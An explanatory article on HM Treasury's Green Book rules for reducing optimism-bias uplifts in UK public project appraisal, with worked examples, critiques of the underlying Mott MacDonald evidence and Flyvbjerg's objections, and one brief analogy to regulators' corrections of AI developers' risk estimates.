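# Reducing optimism-bias uplifts by showing that risks are mitigated: the Green Book rule and its possible use for AI risk estimates

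## What is an optimism-bias uplift, and why may it be reduced?

An optimism-bias uplift is a percentage that officials add to the estimated cost or duration of a public project because similar estimates have proved too low in the past. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, requires it in the Green Book, the government's manual on appraisal (assessing a proposal's costs, benefits and risks before it is approved). The Treasury also tells officials to reduce the uplift as they deal with the project's risks.

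HM Treasury published the current edition, *The Green Book* (2026), in February 2026. Government departments and arm's-length bodies (public agencies at some distance from ministers) must follow it when they develop proposals for significant public spending. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it, and charities that bid for central government money may have to use it too. Ministers still choose the projects, but they consult an appraisal when they do, and an estimate that is far too low can make a poor project look good.

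The errors tend to go in the same direction. HM Treasury lists costs that turn out higher than officials expected, projects that take longer, and benefits that fall short. These errors don't cancel out across a few hundred projects, as evenly spread errors roughly would, so officials must raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits at the very start of an appraisal. The adjustments for costs are much better developed than those for benefits. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias explains that the consultancy Mott MacDonald, which reviewed past projects for the government in 2002, lacked the data to recommend any figure for shortfalls in benefits. Treasury documents often use "optimism bias" for both the human tendency and the percentage, so calling the percentage an uplift distinguishes the two.

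### A £50 million bridge

An example from the previous edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), illustrates the terms. A team estimates that an unusual civil engineering project, such as a bridge, will cost £50 million. This is the base cost, the estimate before any allowance for risk or optimism. Comparable projects overran, so the team adds an uplift of 66 per cent, or £33 million, and presents a figure of £83 million. The outturn is what the bridge has actually cost by the time it opens, and the word also covers how long the work actually took.

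The uplift can change the decision. If the bridge would bring benefits worth £100 million, it would return £2 for every pound spent at the base cost, but only about £1.20 after the uplift. HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a project merely because this ratio is below some threshold, but any promoter would still rather present the higher ratio.

Suppose ten bridges were each estimated to cost £50 million at the same stage of planning, and ended up costing £50 million, £55 million, £60 million, £66 million, £72 million, £80 million, £90 million, £100 million, £117 million and £140 million. The average is £83 million, which is 66 per cent above the estimate. The P50, the figure that a project has an even chance of staying within, is £72 million, since five of the ten cost that or less. The P80 is £100 million. The P90 is £117 million, and only one bridge cost more; HM Treasury explains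 the P90 with a similar example about roads. The Treasury's 66 per cent is also an average of past overruns, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Four of these ten bridges cost more than the £83 million that a 66 per cent uplift would have allowed.

The bridge team can also draw up a quantified risk assessment (QRA), its own estimate of what the project's risks will cost. The team lists what might go wrong and multiplies the probability of each problem by its cost. Suppose the list has three entries, and the team can spend £1 million on boreholes to examine the ground under the piers, which would cut the chance of an unexpected problem there from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

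| Risk | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Expected cost after boreholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ground under the piers | 30% | £20m | £6m | £1m |
| Pipes and cables in the way | 50% | £8m | £4m | £4m |
| Dispute with the contractor | 20% | £10m | £2m | £2m |
| Total | | | £12m | £7m |

With a longer list, the team could use a computer to simulate thousands of possible outcomes and read off its own P50, P80 and P90. These have the same labels as the figures from the ten finished bridges, but they differ because a simulated P80 is only as good as the list used to produce it.

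A UK public project goes through three business cases on its way to approval. The strategic outline case gives the reasons for change and narrows a long list of options to a short one. The outline business case analyses the short list in detail and identifies the preferred option. The full business case follows procurement (the process of finding suppliers) and sets out the final commercial, financial and management arrangements.

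The 66 per cent uplift applies at the outline business case stage. HM Treasury calls it the upper bound for this type of project, and warns that estimates made before that stage may need a larger uplift. By the time the government awards the contract, good risk management should ideally have reduced the uplift to a lower bound, here 6 per cent. Neither bound is a strict limit. For the bridge, reducing the uplift from the upper bound to the lower would cut the allowance from £33 million to £3 million.

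### The inside view and the outside view

The QRA is based on the details of this particular bridge, an approach psychologists call the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and looking at what happened to other bridges. In the example, the inside view gives £12 million and the outside view gives £33 million. The £21 million difference represents everything the team did not think to list or priced too low.

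Two worked examples in the 2022 edition differ even more. In one, HM Treasury assigns probabilities to three possible costs for a facility estimated at £50 million and calculates an expected extra cost of £1 million. The other is the £50 million project with the £33 million uplift. Both examples are invented and they describe different projects, so they are only loosely comparable, but the gap illustrates why the Treasury wanted an outside check.

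That check is formally called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), compares each project's outcome with the estimate made at the same stage as the new one, and applies the average overrun, or a chosen percentile, to the new estimate. The forecaster doesn't need to explain why the projects overran. In 2022 HM Treasury described the uplift as a form of reference class forecasting. The 2026 paragraphs on optimism bias describe the same method without naming it. Officials should measure their own organisation's average past errors, look at similar proposals by similar bodies, and use the Treasury's generic percentages if they have no record of their own. Choosing the class takes judgement, because a narrow class leaves very few cases and a broad one includes projects that have little in common with the new one.

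Overruns can come from strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of cost or risk, as well as from sincere optimism. For example, a promoter who expects a bridge to cost £80 million may write £50 million to get it approved. The 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* described biases "unwittingly inherent" in appraisal, which points to honest error. But the article it cited there for the worldwide pattern, by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, has a title ending in "Error or Lie", which mentions both possibilities.

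Whether teams underestimate costs sincerely or deliberately hardly matters for the starting uplift, because the record of past overruns includes both. The distinction matters much more for reductions. A sincere team may describe its precautions too favourably, but it is at least trying to be accurate. A team that understated the cost to win approval has the same motive to overstate how well it has dealt with the risks.

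### The rule, from 2003 to 2026

The current rule is in paragraphs 6.78 to 6.84 of the 2026 Green Book. Officials apply the uplift at the outset, then estimate the project's specific risks in more detail as the appraisal develops. They may then spend money to prevent, reduce, transfer or avoid a risk, provided this costs less than the risk itself, and they include that spending in the project's core cost. HM Treasury tells them to then reduce the uplift "in proportion to the level of risk prevented".

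The government introduced the uplift and the rule for reducing it together. In January 2003 it announced an explicit adjustment for optimism "for the first time", according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. Until then, officials had discounted future costs and benefits at 6 per cent a year, a rate that in practice often included other allowances. The new edition of the Green Book cut the rate to 3.5 per cent and made the adjustment for optimism explicit. It also let officials lower the adjustment as they developed more reliable cost estimates and did risk work specific to the project. Under that wording, better knowledge was enough to justify a reduction, even if officials had done nothing to prevent the risks. But HM Treasury wanted an independent review of both the costs and the adjustment before any decision.

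By 2022, officials could still lower the uplift as they made more reliable estimates of specific risks, and they were also to lower it in proportion to the steps they had taken to avoid or mitigate risk. HM Treasury added that the link between identifying risks and reducing the uplift was a matter of judgement, "not a mechanistic relationship". It also said that someone independent should verify objective evidence of mitigation before officials made the reduction, for instance through a Gateway Review, in which outside reviewers examine a project at a key decision point.

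The 2026 wording is stricter about what justifies a reduction, because it ties the reduction to risk prevented and no longer to risk merely estimated. However, the seven paragraphs no longer mention independent verification. The omission may be a side effect of editing, since HM Treasury's notice of the new edition describes the book as "radically shorter and simpler". HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, to which the 2026 edition refers any public body that lacks its own data, still requires clear and tangible evidence of mitigation and says that someone independent should verify it.

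### Why allow a reduction at all?

One reason to reduce the uplift is to avoid double counting. Some of the past bridge projects will have hit bad ground, so the general uplift already includes an average amount for it. If the team then adds £6 million from its own list of risks, the estimate covers the same risk twice. HM Treasury argued in 2003 that officials need less of the general allowance as they identify more of a project's specific risks. This argument only justifies moving money from the general uplift to the specific risks, and the total should fall only when the team removes some risk.

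Contingency is the allowance for risks that remain open. Government insures itself, so the approving body normally counts this money towards its own reserves rather than giving it to the project. Under the 2022 formula, the bridge's contingency is the £33 million uplift, less the £12 million of risk on the team's list, plus the £7 million remaining after the boreholes, which comes to £28 million. Adding the base cost and the cost of the boreholes brings the bridge's total to £79 million, down from £83 million. The £4 million saving is the £5 million of risk that the team removed, less the £1 million it spent removing it.

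The 2026 formula is shorter, but it counts some risks twice. HM Treasury now defines contingency as the uplift less the risks prevented, which is £28 million, plus the value of any remaining risk, which is £7 million. Taken literally, this gives £35 million, because the £28 million already includes the £7 million. A team that had never listed its risks would show only £33 million. The reduction was meant to avoid this double counting, which seems more like a mistake made in shortening the formula than a change of policy.

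The other reason for allowing reductions is to give teams an incentive to manage risk. If the uplift stayed at 66 per cent whatever the team did, boreholes would add £1 million to the cost of the bridge and bring no visible gain. In 2003 HM Treasury wrote that it had designed the adjustments to encourage risk work and accurate costing, not to replace them. Under the supplementary guidance, approvers should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as further research or costing, where the uplift remains high. A high uplift may be acceptable in a strategic outline case, but normally not in a full business case. The team therefore has good reason to commission boreholes, but equally good reason to write a persuasive page about them.

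The case for reductions therefore depends on whether documented precautions change what happens on site and predict smaller overruns. The projects in the historical record presumably had surveys and risk lists too, and they overran anyway, so a new team deserves a smaller uplift only if it manages its risks better than those teams did. The same question could arise for AI developers if a regulator expected them to underestimate their own systems' risks and raised their estimates by a set factor. The regulator would then have to decide whether a developer could earn a smaller correction by showing that safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring or limits on access work in practice.

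## How is a reduction calculated?

HM Treasury has published two methods for calculating a reduction. In the older one, officials score how well they have dealt with each common cause of overruns and take off a matching share of the uplift. In the newer one, from June 2026, they estimate the cost of the risk they have prevented and subtract that amount. Both calculations are simple, but they can give very different results for the same project.

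### The five steps

The older method is in the supplementary guidance on optimism bias. HM Treasury took most of it, including the worked examples, from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). Officials first decide what type of project they have, because each type has its own upper and lower bounds.

| Project type | Cost: upper bound | Cost: lower bound | Duration: upper bound | Duration: lower bound |
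|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
| Outsourcing (running costs) | 41% | 0% | none given | none given |

A building or civil engineering project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or very complex or difficult to build. HM Treasury treats a general hospital as standard and a specialist hospital as non-standard, so their starting uplifts are 24 and 51 per cent. If a project combines standard and non-standard work that can't be physically separated, officials can weight the two uplifts by cost. In the guidance's example, a building that is 30 per cent non-standard gets 0.3 × 51 + 0.7 × 24, or 32.1 per cent. The guidance seems to reserve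 this treatment for cases where the smaller part is above 35 per cent, so the example may be inconsistent with the rule. Mott MacDonald warned against applying the figures directly to projects with a large element of research, but HM Treasury's version omits this.

The second step is to start from the upper bound, however confident the team is in its own estimate. Third, officials decide how far they can reduce that percentage. Fourth, they multiply the capital cost by the remaining percentage and add the result to the project's cost. Fifth, a reviewer checks the evidence for the reduction.

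Most of the arithmetic is in the third step. The guidance lists 21 contributory factors, grouped under procurement, the project itself, the client, the environment and external influences. Each factor has a share of the uplift, which reflects how much it contributed to overruns in the projects that Mott MacDonald reviewed. These are the main shares of the cost uplift, in per cent:

| Contributory factor | Standard buildings | Non-standard buildings | Standard civil engineering | Non-standard civil engineering | Equipment and development |
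|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 34 | 23 | 10 | 35 | 18 |
| Disputes and claims | 29 | 11 | 21 | – | – |
| Degree of innovation | 4 | 9 | – | 9 | 17 |
| Poor project intelligence | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Environmental impact | – | – | 22 | 5 | – |
| The economy | 11 | 13 | 7 | 3 | – |
| Legislation and regulation | 3 | 7 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Technology | – | 5 | – | 8 | 18 |
| All other factors | 17 | 26 | 33 | 23 | 38 |

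"Poor project intelligence" mostly means too little investigation of the site. A dash means the guidance gives the factor no share for that type of project, so a team gets no reduction for dealing with it. Mott MacDonald still told teams to manage every factor, including those with no recorded share.

For each factor, the team chooses a mitigation factor between 0.0, for a cause it has not dealt with at all, and 1.0, for one it has fully dealt with. The formula is then:

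**remaining uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of (factor share × mitigation factor))**

Each factor's share is a percentage of the uplift, which is a percentage of the base cost. If a team has half mitigated a factor with a 10 per cent share, it removes 5 per cent of the uplift. For a non-standard building, that lowers the uplift by 2.55 percentage points, from 51 to 48.45 per cent.

### A £100 million specialist hospital

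The guidance applies the formula to a specialist hospital with a base cost of £100 million. With no mitigation, the uplift is 51 per cent and the total is £151 million. The team has worked on five of the contributory factors. The fifth column below shows how much the work on each factor reduces the £51 million allowance.

| Factor | What the team relies on | Share | Mitigation factor | Cut in the allowance | Cost of mitigation |
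|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | It will consider only contractors who have delivered this type of project | 5% | 1.0 | £2.55m | £0 |
| Design complexity | The design worked on a similar project, and experienced designers are in place | 3% | 1.0 | £1.53m | £140,000 |
| Inadequate business case | The early business case is competent but needs more detail | 23% | 0.4 | £4.69m | £700,000 |
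| Poor project intelligence | Research on demand exists and needs a review | 6% | 1.0 | £3.06m | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | The owner surveyed the site within the past five years | 1% | 1.0 | £0.51m | £40,000 |

The share of the uplift removed by mitigation is 5 + 3 + (23 × 0.4) + 6 + 1, or 24.2 per cent. The remaining 75.8 per cent of the original 51 per cent uplift is 38.7 per cent, which HM Treasury rounds to 39. This gives an estimate of £139 million. Adding the £0.89 million spent on mitigation brings the total to £139.89 million, about £11 million less than the original £151 million.

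The same method works for time. The team expects construction to take 28 months, and the upper bound of 39 per cent raises this to 38.9 months. The shares for delay are slightly different, and the same five measures remove 23.8 per cent of the uplift. That leaves an uplift of 29.7 per cent and a forecast of 36.3 months.

By the time the government awards the contract, the team should ideally have reduced the uplift to the lower bound of 4 per cent. The guidance assumes that this costs £7 million in risk management in all, and the total falls to £111 million. Mott MacDonald noted that reaching the lower bound means removing 92 per cent of the uplift, a figure that HM Treasury dropped from its version. The five factors in the example add up to only 38 per cent, even if the team fully mitigates each one. The other 54 percentage points would have to come from factors outside the example, such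 as disputes, innovation, new legislation and the state of the economy.

The scores in the example are also generous, because three of the four factors with full marks depend partly on work the team has yet to do. It still has to choose a contractor, review its research on demand, and carry out a site inspection and a limited ground investigation. The research on demand is also an odd fit for its factor, poor project intelligence, which the appendix to the guidance illustrates with inadequate ground investigation and surveying, without mentioning demand. Yet a £10,000 review of that research takes £3.06 million off the allowance, or £306 for every pound spent.

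### How much depends on one score

The business case has by far the largest share in the hospital example, and its mitigation factor of 0.4 is the only partial score. The guidance explains it by saying that the business case needs more detail. It doesn't explain why this makes the score 0.4 rather than 0.2 or 0.6. Changing that score, and keeping everything else the same, has a large effect on the total:

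| Score for the business case | Share of uplift managed away | Remaining uplift | Total, including mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 15.0% | 43.4% | £144.2m |
| 0.2 | 19.6% | 41.0% | £141.9m |
| 0.4 | 24.2% | 38.7% | £139.5m |
| 0.6 | 28.8% | 36.3% | £137.2m |
| 0.8 | 33.4% | 34.0% | £134.9m |
| 1.0 | 38.0% | 31.6% | £132.5m |

(The 0.4 row is slightly below the official £139.89 million because it uses the unrounded uplift.) Each 0.1 change in this score changes the estimate by £1.17 million, more than the team spends on all five measures. Across its full range, the score can change the estimate by £11.7 million, compared with £7.65 million for the other four factors together.

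The business case matters even more for an unusual civil engineering project, where it accounts for 35 per cent of the uplift. For the £50 million bridge, with its £33 million uplift, the business case score alone could change the estimate by £11.55 million. HM Treasury asks officials to test how sensitive their results are to the uplift, which would show this effect, but neither worked example includes such a test.

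The guidance defines only the two ends of the scoring scale and describes everything between them as partial mitigation, which affects the other factors as well. Suppose a stricter reviewer of the hospital gives 1.0 only for finished work. The design keeps its 1.0, the contractor, project intelligence and site factors get 0.5 each, and the business case gets 0.2. The share managed away falls from 24.2 to 13.6 per cent, and the remaining uplift rises to 44.1 per cent. With the same evidence, the two reviewers would differ by £5.4 million, and the guidance gives no way to tell which was right.

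### Option Spruce

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) takes a different approach in its example of Option Spruce, a non-standard civil engineering project with a base cost of £100 million. An uplift of 66 per cent adds £66 million, for a total of £166 million. As the appraisal develops, the team identifies a single risk that would add £30 million to the cost if it happened. The team spends £10 million on a measure that fully prevents it.

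HM Treasury subtracts the £30 million from the £66 million, leaving an uplift of £36 million, and adds the £10 million to the base cost, making £110 million. There are no other identified risks, so the contingency is the remaining £36 million. The £110 million and £36 million add up to £146 million, £20 million less than before, although the example doesn't include this total. HM Treasury assigns the £110 million to the economic part of the business case and the £36 million to the financial part. An official who compared options using £110 million as the full cost would leave out the uplift, which the Green Book requires in appraisals.

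This calculation does not use contributory factors, shares or mitigation factors. The example takes only the 66 per cent from the older guidance. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) recommends the new worked examples to people developing business cases, so many officials will presumably copy this one.

Suppose the £30 million risk was bad ground. Under the older method, the relevant factors would be site characteristics, with a share of 5 per cent, and poor project intelligence, with 9 per cent. If both were judged fully mitigated, the reduction would be 14 per cent of the £66 million, or £9.24 million, which is less than a third of the reduction in the Spruce example. Because the measure costs £10 million, it would make a net loss of £0.76 million under the older method, compared with a net saving of £20 million under the other official method, used in the Spruce example.

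The methods give such different results because they measure different things. The older one uses the share of past overruns that came from a particular cause, whatever the size of that risk in the new project. This is crude, but it limits what a team can claim for any one factor. Pound-for-pound subtraction uses the team's own figure for the risk, so it can account for an unusually large risk that the average share would miss. However, it also brings back the inside view that the calculation was meant to correct. A team that valued the same risk at £40 million would get another £10 million off its uplift without doing any more work.

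Subtraction can also push the uplift below zero. A team that found and prevented three £30 million risks would subtract £90 million from a £66 million uplift, leaving minus £24 million. A reviewer would probably notice a negative uplift, but might not notice the same problem if the uplift ended up just above zero.

### What if the risk had only a 30 per cent chance?

The Spruce example doesn't give the probability of the risk. It subtracts the full £30 million, which makes sense only if the risk was certain to happen or if £30 million was already its expected cost. The wording suggests neither, since the extra cost arises only "if the risk materialises".

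Suppose a problem had a 30 per cent chance of costing a project £30 million. Its expected cost would be £9 million, and removing it should reduce the uplift by that amount, because the uplift is an average of past overruns. If three out of ten similar projects each lost £30 million to this problem, it added £9 million to the average overrun across all ten.

| Chance of the risk | Expected cost | Remaining uplift | Total, including £10m of mitigation | Change from £166m |
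|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £30m | £36m | £146m | −£20m |
| 50% | £15m | £51m | £161m | −£5m |
| 30% | £9m | £57m | £167m | +£1m |

At a 30 per cent chance, the measure makes the project £1 million more expensive on average, so it fails the Green Book's test that prevention must cost less than the risk it prevents. The break-even chance is one in three. Without a probability, the official arithmetic would record a £20 million saving in all of these cases, and a team could get a large reduction by preventing something that was unlikely to happen.

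Even if the problem was certain to occur on Spruce, subtracting the full £30 million would not be justified. If it happened on only three in ten of the earlier projects, the uplift includes only £9 million for it. Spruce was then a worse prospect than the average project before mitigation, and its estimate should have been £21 million higher. Preventing the problem removes that £21 million as well as the £9 million in the uplift, so the original estimate should still fall by only £9 million.

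### Other weaknesses in the arithmetic

The older formula can also take the uplift below 4 per cent, the lower bound that HM Treasury hopes a well-managed project will reach. If the hospital team gave itself 1.0 for every factor, the remaining uplift would be 51 × (1 − 1), which is zero. Mott MacDonald set the lower bounds separately, by allowing for recent improvements in practice, so the formula can go below them. A cautious official could treat 4 per cent as a floor, but the guidance doesn't require it.

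Critics writing on the London School of Economics blog want to raise the lower bound to only 10 percentage points below the upper bound. If the hospital's upper bound stayed at 51 per cent, its uplift could not fall below 41 per cent, which would rule out even the modest reduction to 39 per cent in the worked example.

Some of the factors are largely outside a team's control. External influences account for 27 per cent of the hospital's cost uplift, including 13 per cent for the economy and 7 per cent for legislation. The guidance's examples include stock market crashes and changes in required standards. A team that fully mitigated every other factor would still have an uplift of 13.8 per cent, more than three times the lower bound of 4 per cent. To reach the lower bound, it would have to claim that it had also mitigated about 70 per cent of the external influences. The problem is worse for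 delays to unusual civil engineering projects, where politics and the economy together account for 43 per cent of the uplift.

Teams can reduce their exposure to outside events that they can't prevent. For example, a fixed-price contract may protect the government from rising costs. But HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) notes that the government normally has to pay a supplier to take on a risk. Part of the reduction in the uplift should therefore reappear as a higher contract price.

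Improving the business case can raise the base cost in a similar way. The appendix to the older guidance gives examples of what an inadequate business case leaves out, such as unanticipated services and overlooked facilities. Correcting the business case means adding those items to the estimate. HM Treasury acknowledges that better scoping may greatly change a project's costs, but the hospital's base cost stays at £100 million throughout the example.

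Suppose the extra work on the hospital's business case revealed £6 million of missing facilities. With a base cost of £106 million and the same 38.7 per cent uplift, the total including mitigation would be about £147.9 million. The saving would shrink from about £11 million to £3 million because the original estimate was wrong, even though the team had done exactly what the guidance wanted. A team that completed the paperwork without looking hard for missing items would appear to have done better.

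The formula also adds up the shares as if the causes of overruns were separate, but in practice the causes overlap. Vague specifications, which come under the business case factor, can lead to the claims for scope changes that come under disputes. One ground survey could support high scores for both site characteristics and project intelligence, so adding the shares could credit the same precaution twice. The formula could also give too little credit if a better business case prevented disputes but the team scored only the business case.

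### Who checks the evidence?

Because the scores leave so much room for judgement, the method depends heavily on someone checking them. Mott MacDonald wrote that officials must observe "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation, and have it "independently verified", before they reduce the uplift. HM Treasury kept both phrases but softened the second requirement, saying that officials "must" observe the evidence but that it "should" be independently verified.

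The original idea of independence was fairly loose, since Mott MacDonald suggested that a Gateway Review, internal audit or another "semi-independent departmental body" could check the calculation. HM Treasury's version names only the Gateway Review, as one possible procedure. Neither specifies what evidence would justify a particular score, so a reviewer could confirm that a ground survey took place and still have no basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.9.

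HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), the web page that hosts the older document, gives April 2013 as the publication date and lists no later update, so the verification clause still stands. But HM Treasury left the clause out of the 2026 Green Book's passage on optimism bias. A public body that has its own data, and so doesn't need the older guidance, could therefore reduce its uplift without seeing the clause.

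The new worked examples cite the older guidance for the 66 per cent uplift, then reduce it without mentioning evidence or a reviewer. The business case guidance tells officials to reduce the uplift in proportion to the reduction in risk, and refers them to the Green Book for recommended percentages. The Green Book has no table of these percentages, so an official has to follow a second link to the document that contains the clause.

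Independent reviewers still examine major projects under the 2026 business case guidance. But in the checklist that HM Treasury offers them for the outline business case, the entry on this is just "Optimism bias", with no prompt to check whether the team has reduced the uplift or on what evidence. The checklist for the full business case, the last approval before the government signs contracts, includes a final estimate of contingency but not optimism bias.

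## What was the case for allowing reductions, and who objected?

The reduction formula assumes that if a team deals with a cause of past overruns, it will prevent a matching share of its own project's overrun. HM Treasury took this assumption from Mott MacDonald's study of finished projects. The study recorded what people blamed for overruns, but it didn't compare projects that had dealt with a particular cause to projects that hadn't.

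### What did Mott MacDonald measure?

HM Treasury gave Mott MacDonald a list of 60 projects from the previous 20 years, and the firm added 20 more. Only 50 had good enough records to analyse, all of them worth more than £40 million in 2001 prices. Of these, 39 used traditional contracts, which left the public sector with much of the risk from design, ground conditions and weather. The other 11 used private finance, mostly under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), in which a company pays for and builds a facility and the government pays to use it over many years.

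| Project type | Traditional projects | Privately financed projects | Upper bound for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 14 | 3 | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 0 | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 4 | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 0 | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 1 | 1 | 200% |
| Outsourcing | 1 | 3 | 41% |

The upper bounds reflect the average overruns of the traditional projects, and some are based on very few projects. The 44 per cent bound for standard civil engineering comes from at most three roads, and Mott MacDonald acknowledged that one project with a major environmental problem had strongly influenced it. The only traditional equipment project on the list is a ship lift at Faslane.

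To find what caused each project's overrun, researchers filled in a form that divided the whole overrun among the contributory factors. They relied on interviews, and Mott MacDonald acknowledged that the answers depended on how each interviewee interpreted events. The firm then averaged each factor's share for each type of project. It left out projects that came in below their estimates, because they had no overrun to explain.

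That makes sense for a list of causes, but the successful projects could have shown whether mitigation works. Suppose the managers of ten bridges blame poor ground surveys for 9 per cent of their overruns. Someone would have to compare bridges that had thorough surveys with bridges that didn't to find out whether better surveys would have saved that money. If both groups hit bad ground equally often and paid equally for it, the thorough surveys saved nothing, however many managers blamed poor ones. The researchers couldn't make this comparison because the form had no entry for how thoroughly a team had dealt with each risk.

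Mott MacDonald inferred the effect of good management instead. Where a factor had contributed nothing to overruns, the firm concluded that teams had managed it effectively, although some may have been lucky. It also treated the size of an overrun as a measure of how much risk a team had left unmanaged. By that definition, every well-managed project has a small overrun, and no data could show otherwise. The firm did report that teams that put effort into managing risks early tended to have smaller overruns. It illustrated this with a curve but published no measurements of effort.

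The shares in the scoring table that officials use for reductions also differ more from the interview results than they appear to. For traditional equipment projects, the recorded causes of extra cost were an inadequate business case (58 per cent), environmental impact (19 per cent), late involvement of the contractor (12 per cent) and a complex contract (11 per cent). In the table, the business case has only 18 per cent, environmental impact has nothing, and technology and innovation, which had no recorded share, together have 35 per cent. Mott MacDonald doesn't explain the change. It may have drawn on its wider experience, since it names technology as a cause of overruns on projects outside the study.

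Mott MacDonald found evidence that the sponsors of several projects had tailored their cost estimates to the figure they needed for approval. None of the 21 contributory factors in the table covers this practice, known as strategic misrepresentation. A team could therefore score well on every factor, and remove the whole uplift, without anyone asking whether it had chosen its base cost to win approval.

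### Where did the lower bounds come from?

Mott MacDonald said the lower bounds took account of improvements during the 20 years it studied and of new ways of procuring projects in the last five, but it showed no calculation leading from these improvements to a lower bound of 3 per cent for an ordinary road or 6 per cent for an unusual bridge.

The best evidence of improvement came from annual returns that government departments sent to HM Treasury's Central Unit on Procurement. These covered many smaller projects, with an average value of £10.9 million in the 1994–95 study. The average cost overrun fell from 37.6 per cent in 1990–91 to 23.0, 19.2, 13.8 and then 12.0 per cent in 1994–95. Mott MacDonald attributed the fall to risk management, more careful definition of projects, closer cost monitoring and several other practices. That is plausible, but the practices spread over the same period,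 so it is impossible to tell from the trend how much any one of them saved. Even the final 12 per cent is higher than every lower bound for cost, including the 10 per cent for equipment.

The study's own projects overran their contract-award estimates by an average of 21 per cent, even though a well-managed project should have reached its lower bound by that stage. That average included the privately financed projects, which had much smaller overruns. Some of the projects were old and badly managed, so a good modern team might well do better. But the study didn't identify a group of well-managed traditional projects that had finished within 3 or 6 per cent of their contract-award estimates.

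Part of the uplift also seems to disappear between the early business case and contract award because the base cost goes up, which has little to do with mitigation. The study's average overrun was 38 per cent measured from the earlier estimates and 21 per cent measured from the estimates at contract award. At those rates, a project first estimated at £100 million would end up costing £138 million, and its estimate at contract award would have been about £114 million. That figure is rough, because it is calculated from averages that may cover slightly different sets of projects. The official hospital example leaves out this effect because its base cost never changes.

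### Did private finance make the lower bounds look achievable?

The 11 privately financed projects had an average capital cost overrun of 1 per cent. Mott MacDonald counted private finance among the changes that had reduced overruns, and it based the lower bounds partly on new procurement practices. If the results for private finance understated overruns, the lower bounds may be too low.

Pollock, Price and Player (2007) argued that those results were unreliable. They reviewed five studies that HM Treasury had cited as evidence that PFI reduced cost and time overruns, and found that only one claimed to compare PFI with traditional procurement. They called that study's results uninterpretable because of selection bias, flaws in the analysis and a sample of only 11 of 451 PFI projects. They concluded that the Green Book favoured PFI without evidence.

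Mott MacDonald's method of measuring overruns supports this criticism. The firm compared the outcomes of traditional projects with estimates from the strategic or outline business case, but compared those of privately financed projects with estimates from the full business case, when much more was known. For privately financed projects, it also counted only the extra capital the government had to pay. If a contractor overspent by £20 million and absorbed the loss, the study recorded no overrun. That is a fair measure of the cost to the government at that point, but it doesn't show that the building work went to plan, or how much the contractor had charged in advance for taking the risk.

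Mott MacDonald had already acknowledged some of these problems. It said the sample was small because there had been few large public projects to study, and that the different starting points accounted for some of the gap. It also intended the same bounds to apply to both kinds of procurement. This is a better defence against the charge of concealment than against the charge of weak evidence. The criticism from Pollock and colleagues removes one of the few sets of results that came close to the lower bounds, though it doesn't show that those bounds are unattainable.

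### Flyvbjerg's objection

The Department for Transport commissioned its own uplifts from Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) based the uplifts on the recorded overruns of 252 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in Europe and North America. For a road at the point of approval, he recommended an uplift of 15 per cent for an even chance of staying within budget, or 32 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. For rail, the figures were 40 and 57 per cent.

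Flyvbjerg knew planners would want to lower these uplifts as risk management improved, but he thought they should generally wait for firm evidence from audits of finished projects. By his account, overruns on these kinds of transport project had been high for 70 years, with no sign of falling. Forecasting methods had improved greatly over that time, so planners in any of those decades could have argued that their methods were better than the ones behind the historical record, but they would have been wrong to expect smaller overruns.

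Flyvbjerg worried that optimism would return through the adjustment. Suppose the record of past roads gives an uplift of 32 per cent, and a team argues that its excellent risk management justifies only 10 per cent. The final figure then depends on the team's opinion of its own project, which is the inside view that the uplift was supposed to correct. He saw a case for treating a project's own budget as a realistic middle estimate only if the project's risk analysis and mitigation went beyond those of the average project in the record.

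Mott MacDonald recommended an independent check that was less demanding than Flyvbjerg's test, because a reviewer could do it before construction began by confirming that a survey or risk plan existed. Flyvbjerg wanted to know whether projects with such practices had finished closer to their estimates. If they had, the uplift would fall for the whole class of projects, not just for a team that could describe its precautions well.

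If one project earned a reduction and then stayed within budget, that would be weak evidence that the reduction was justified. It would take many finished projects to show that. In Mott MacDonald's study, the average cost overrun was 38 per cent but the median was only 19 per cent, because a few projects had very large overruns. A typical project would therefore overrun by much less than an uplift based on the average, even if its team had done nothing special to reduce its risks.

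The claim that overruns hadn't fallen in 70 years seems to conflict with the departments' returns, which showed a steep fall. Both could be true, since Flyvbjerg studied transport infrastructure while the returns covered government building work in general, much of it fairly small. An official appraising a large railway should give more weight to the record of large railways.

### When would Flyvbjerg allow a reduction?

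Flyvbjerg made an exception for projects whose base cost already includes the risks. If a team has budgeted for the risks found by advanced risk analysis, adding the full uplift would count them twice. He still wanted evidence that the budget included this money, such as a higher cost per mile than on similar earlier projects, where better risk assessment could explain the difference.

Suppose earlier roads had budgets of £10 million a mile but typically cost £11.5 million. A new team that has priced its risks properly might budget £11.5 million from the start. The usual 15 per cent uplift would raise this to about £13.2 million, so a reduction makes sense. Another team that has held a risk workshop but still budgets £10 million a mile would get no reduction, because its budget shows no sign of allowing for the risks.

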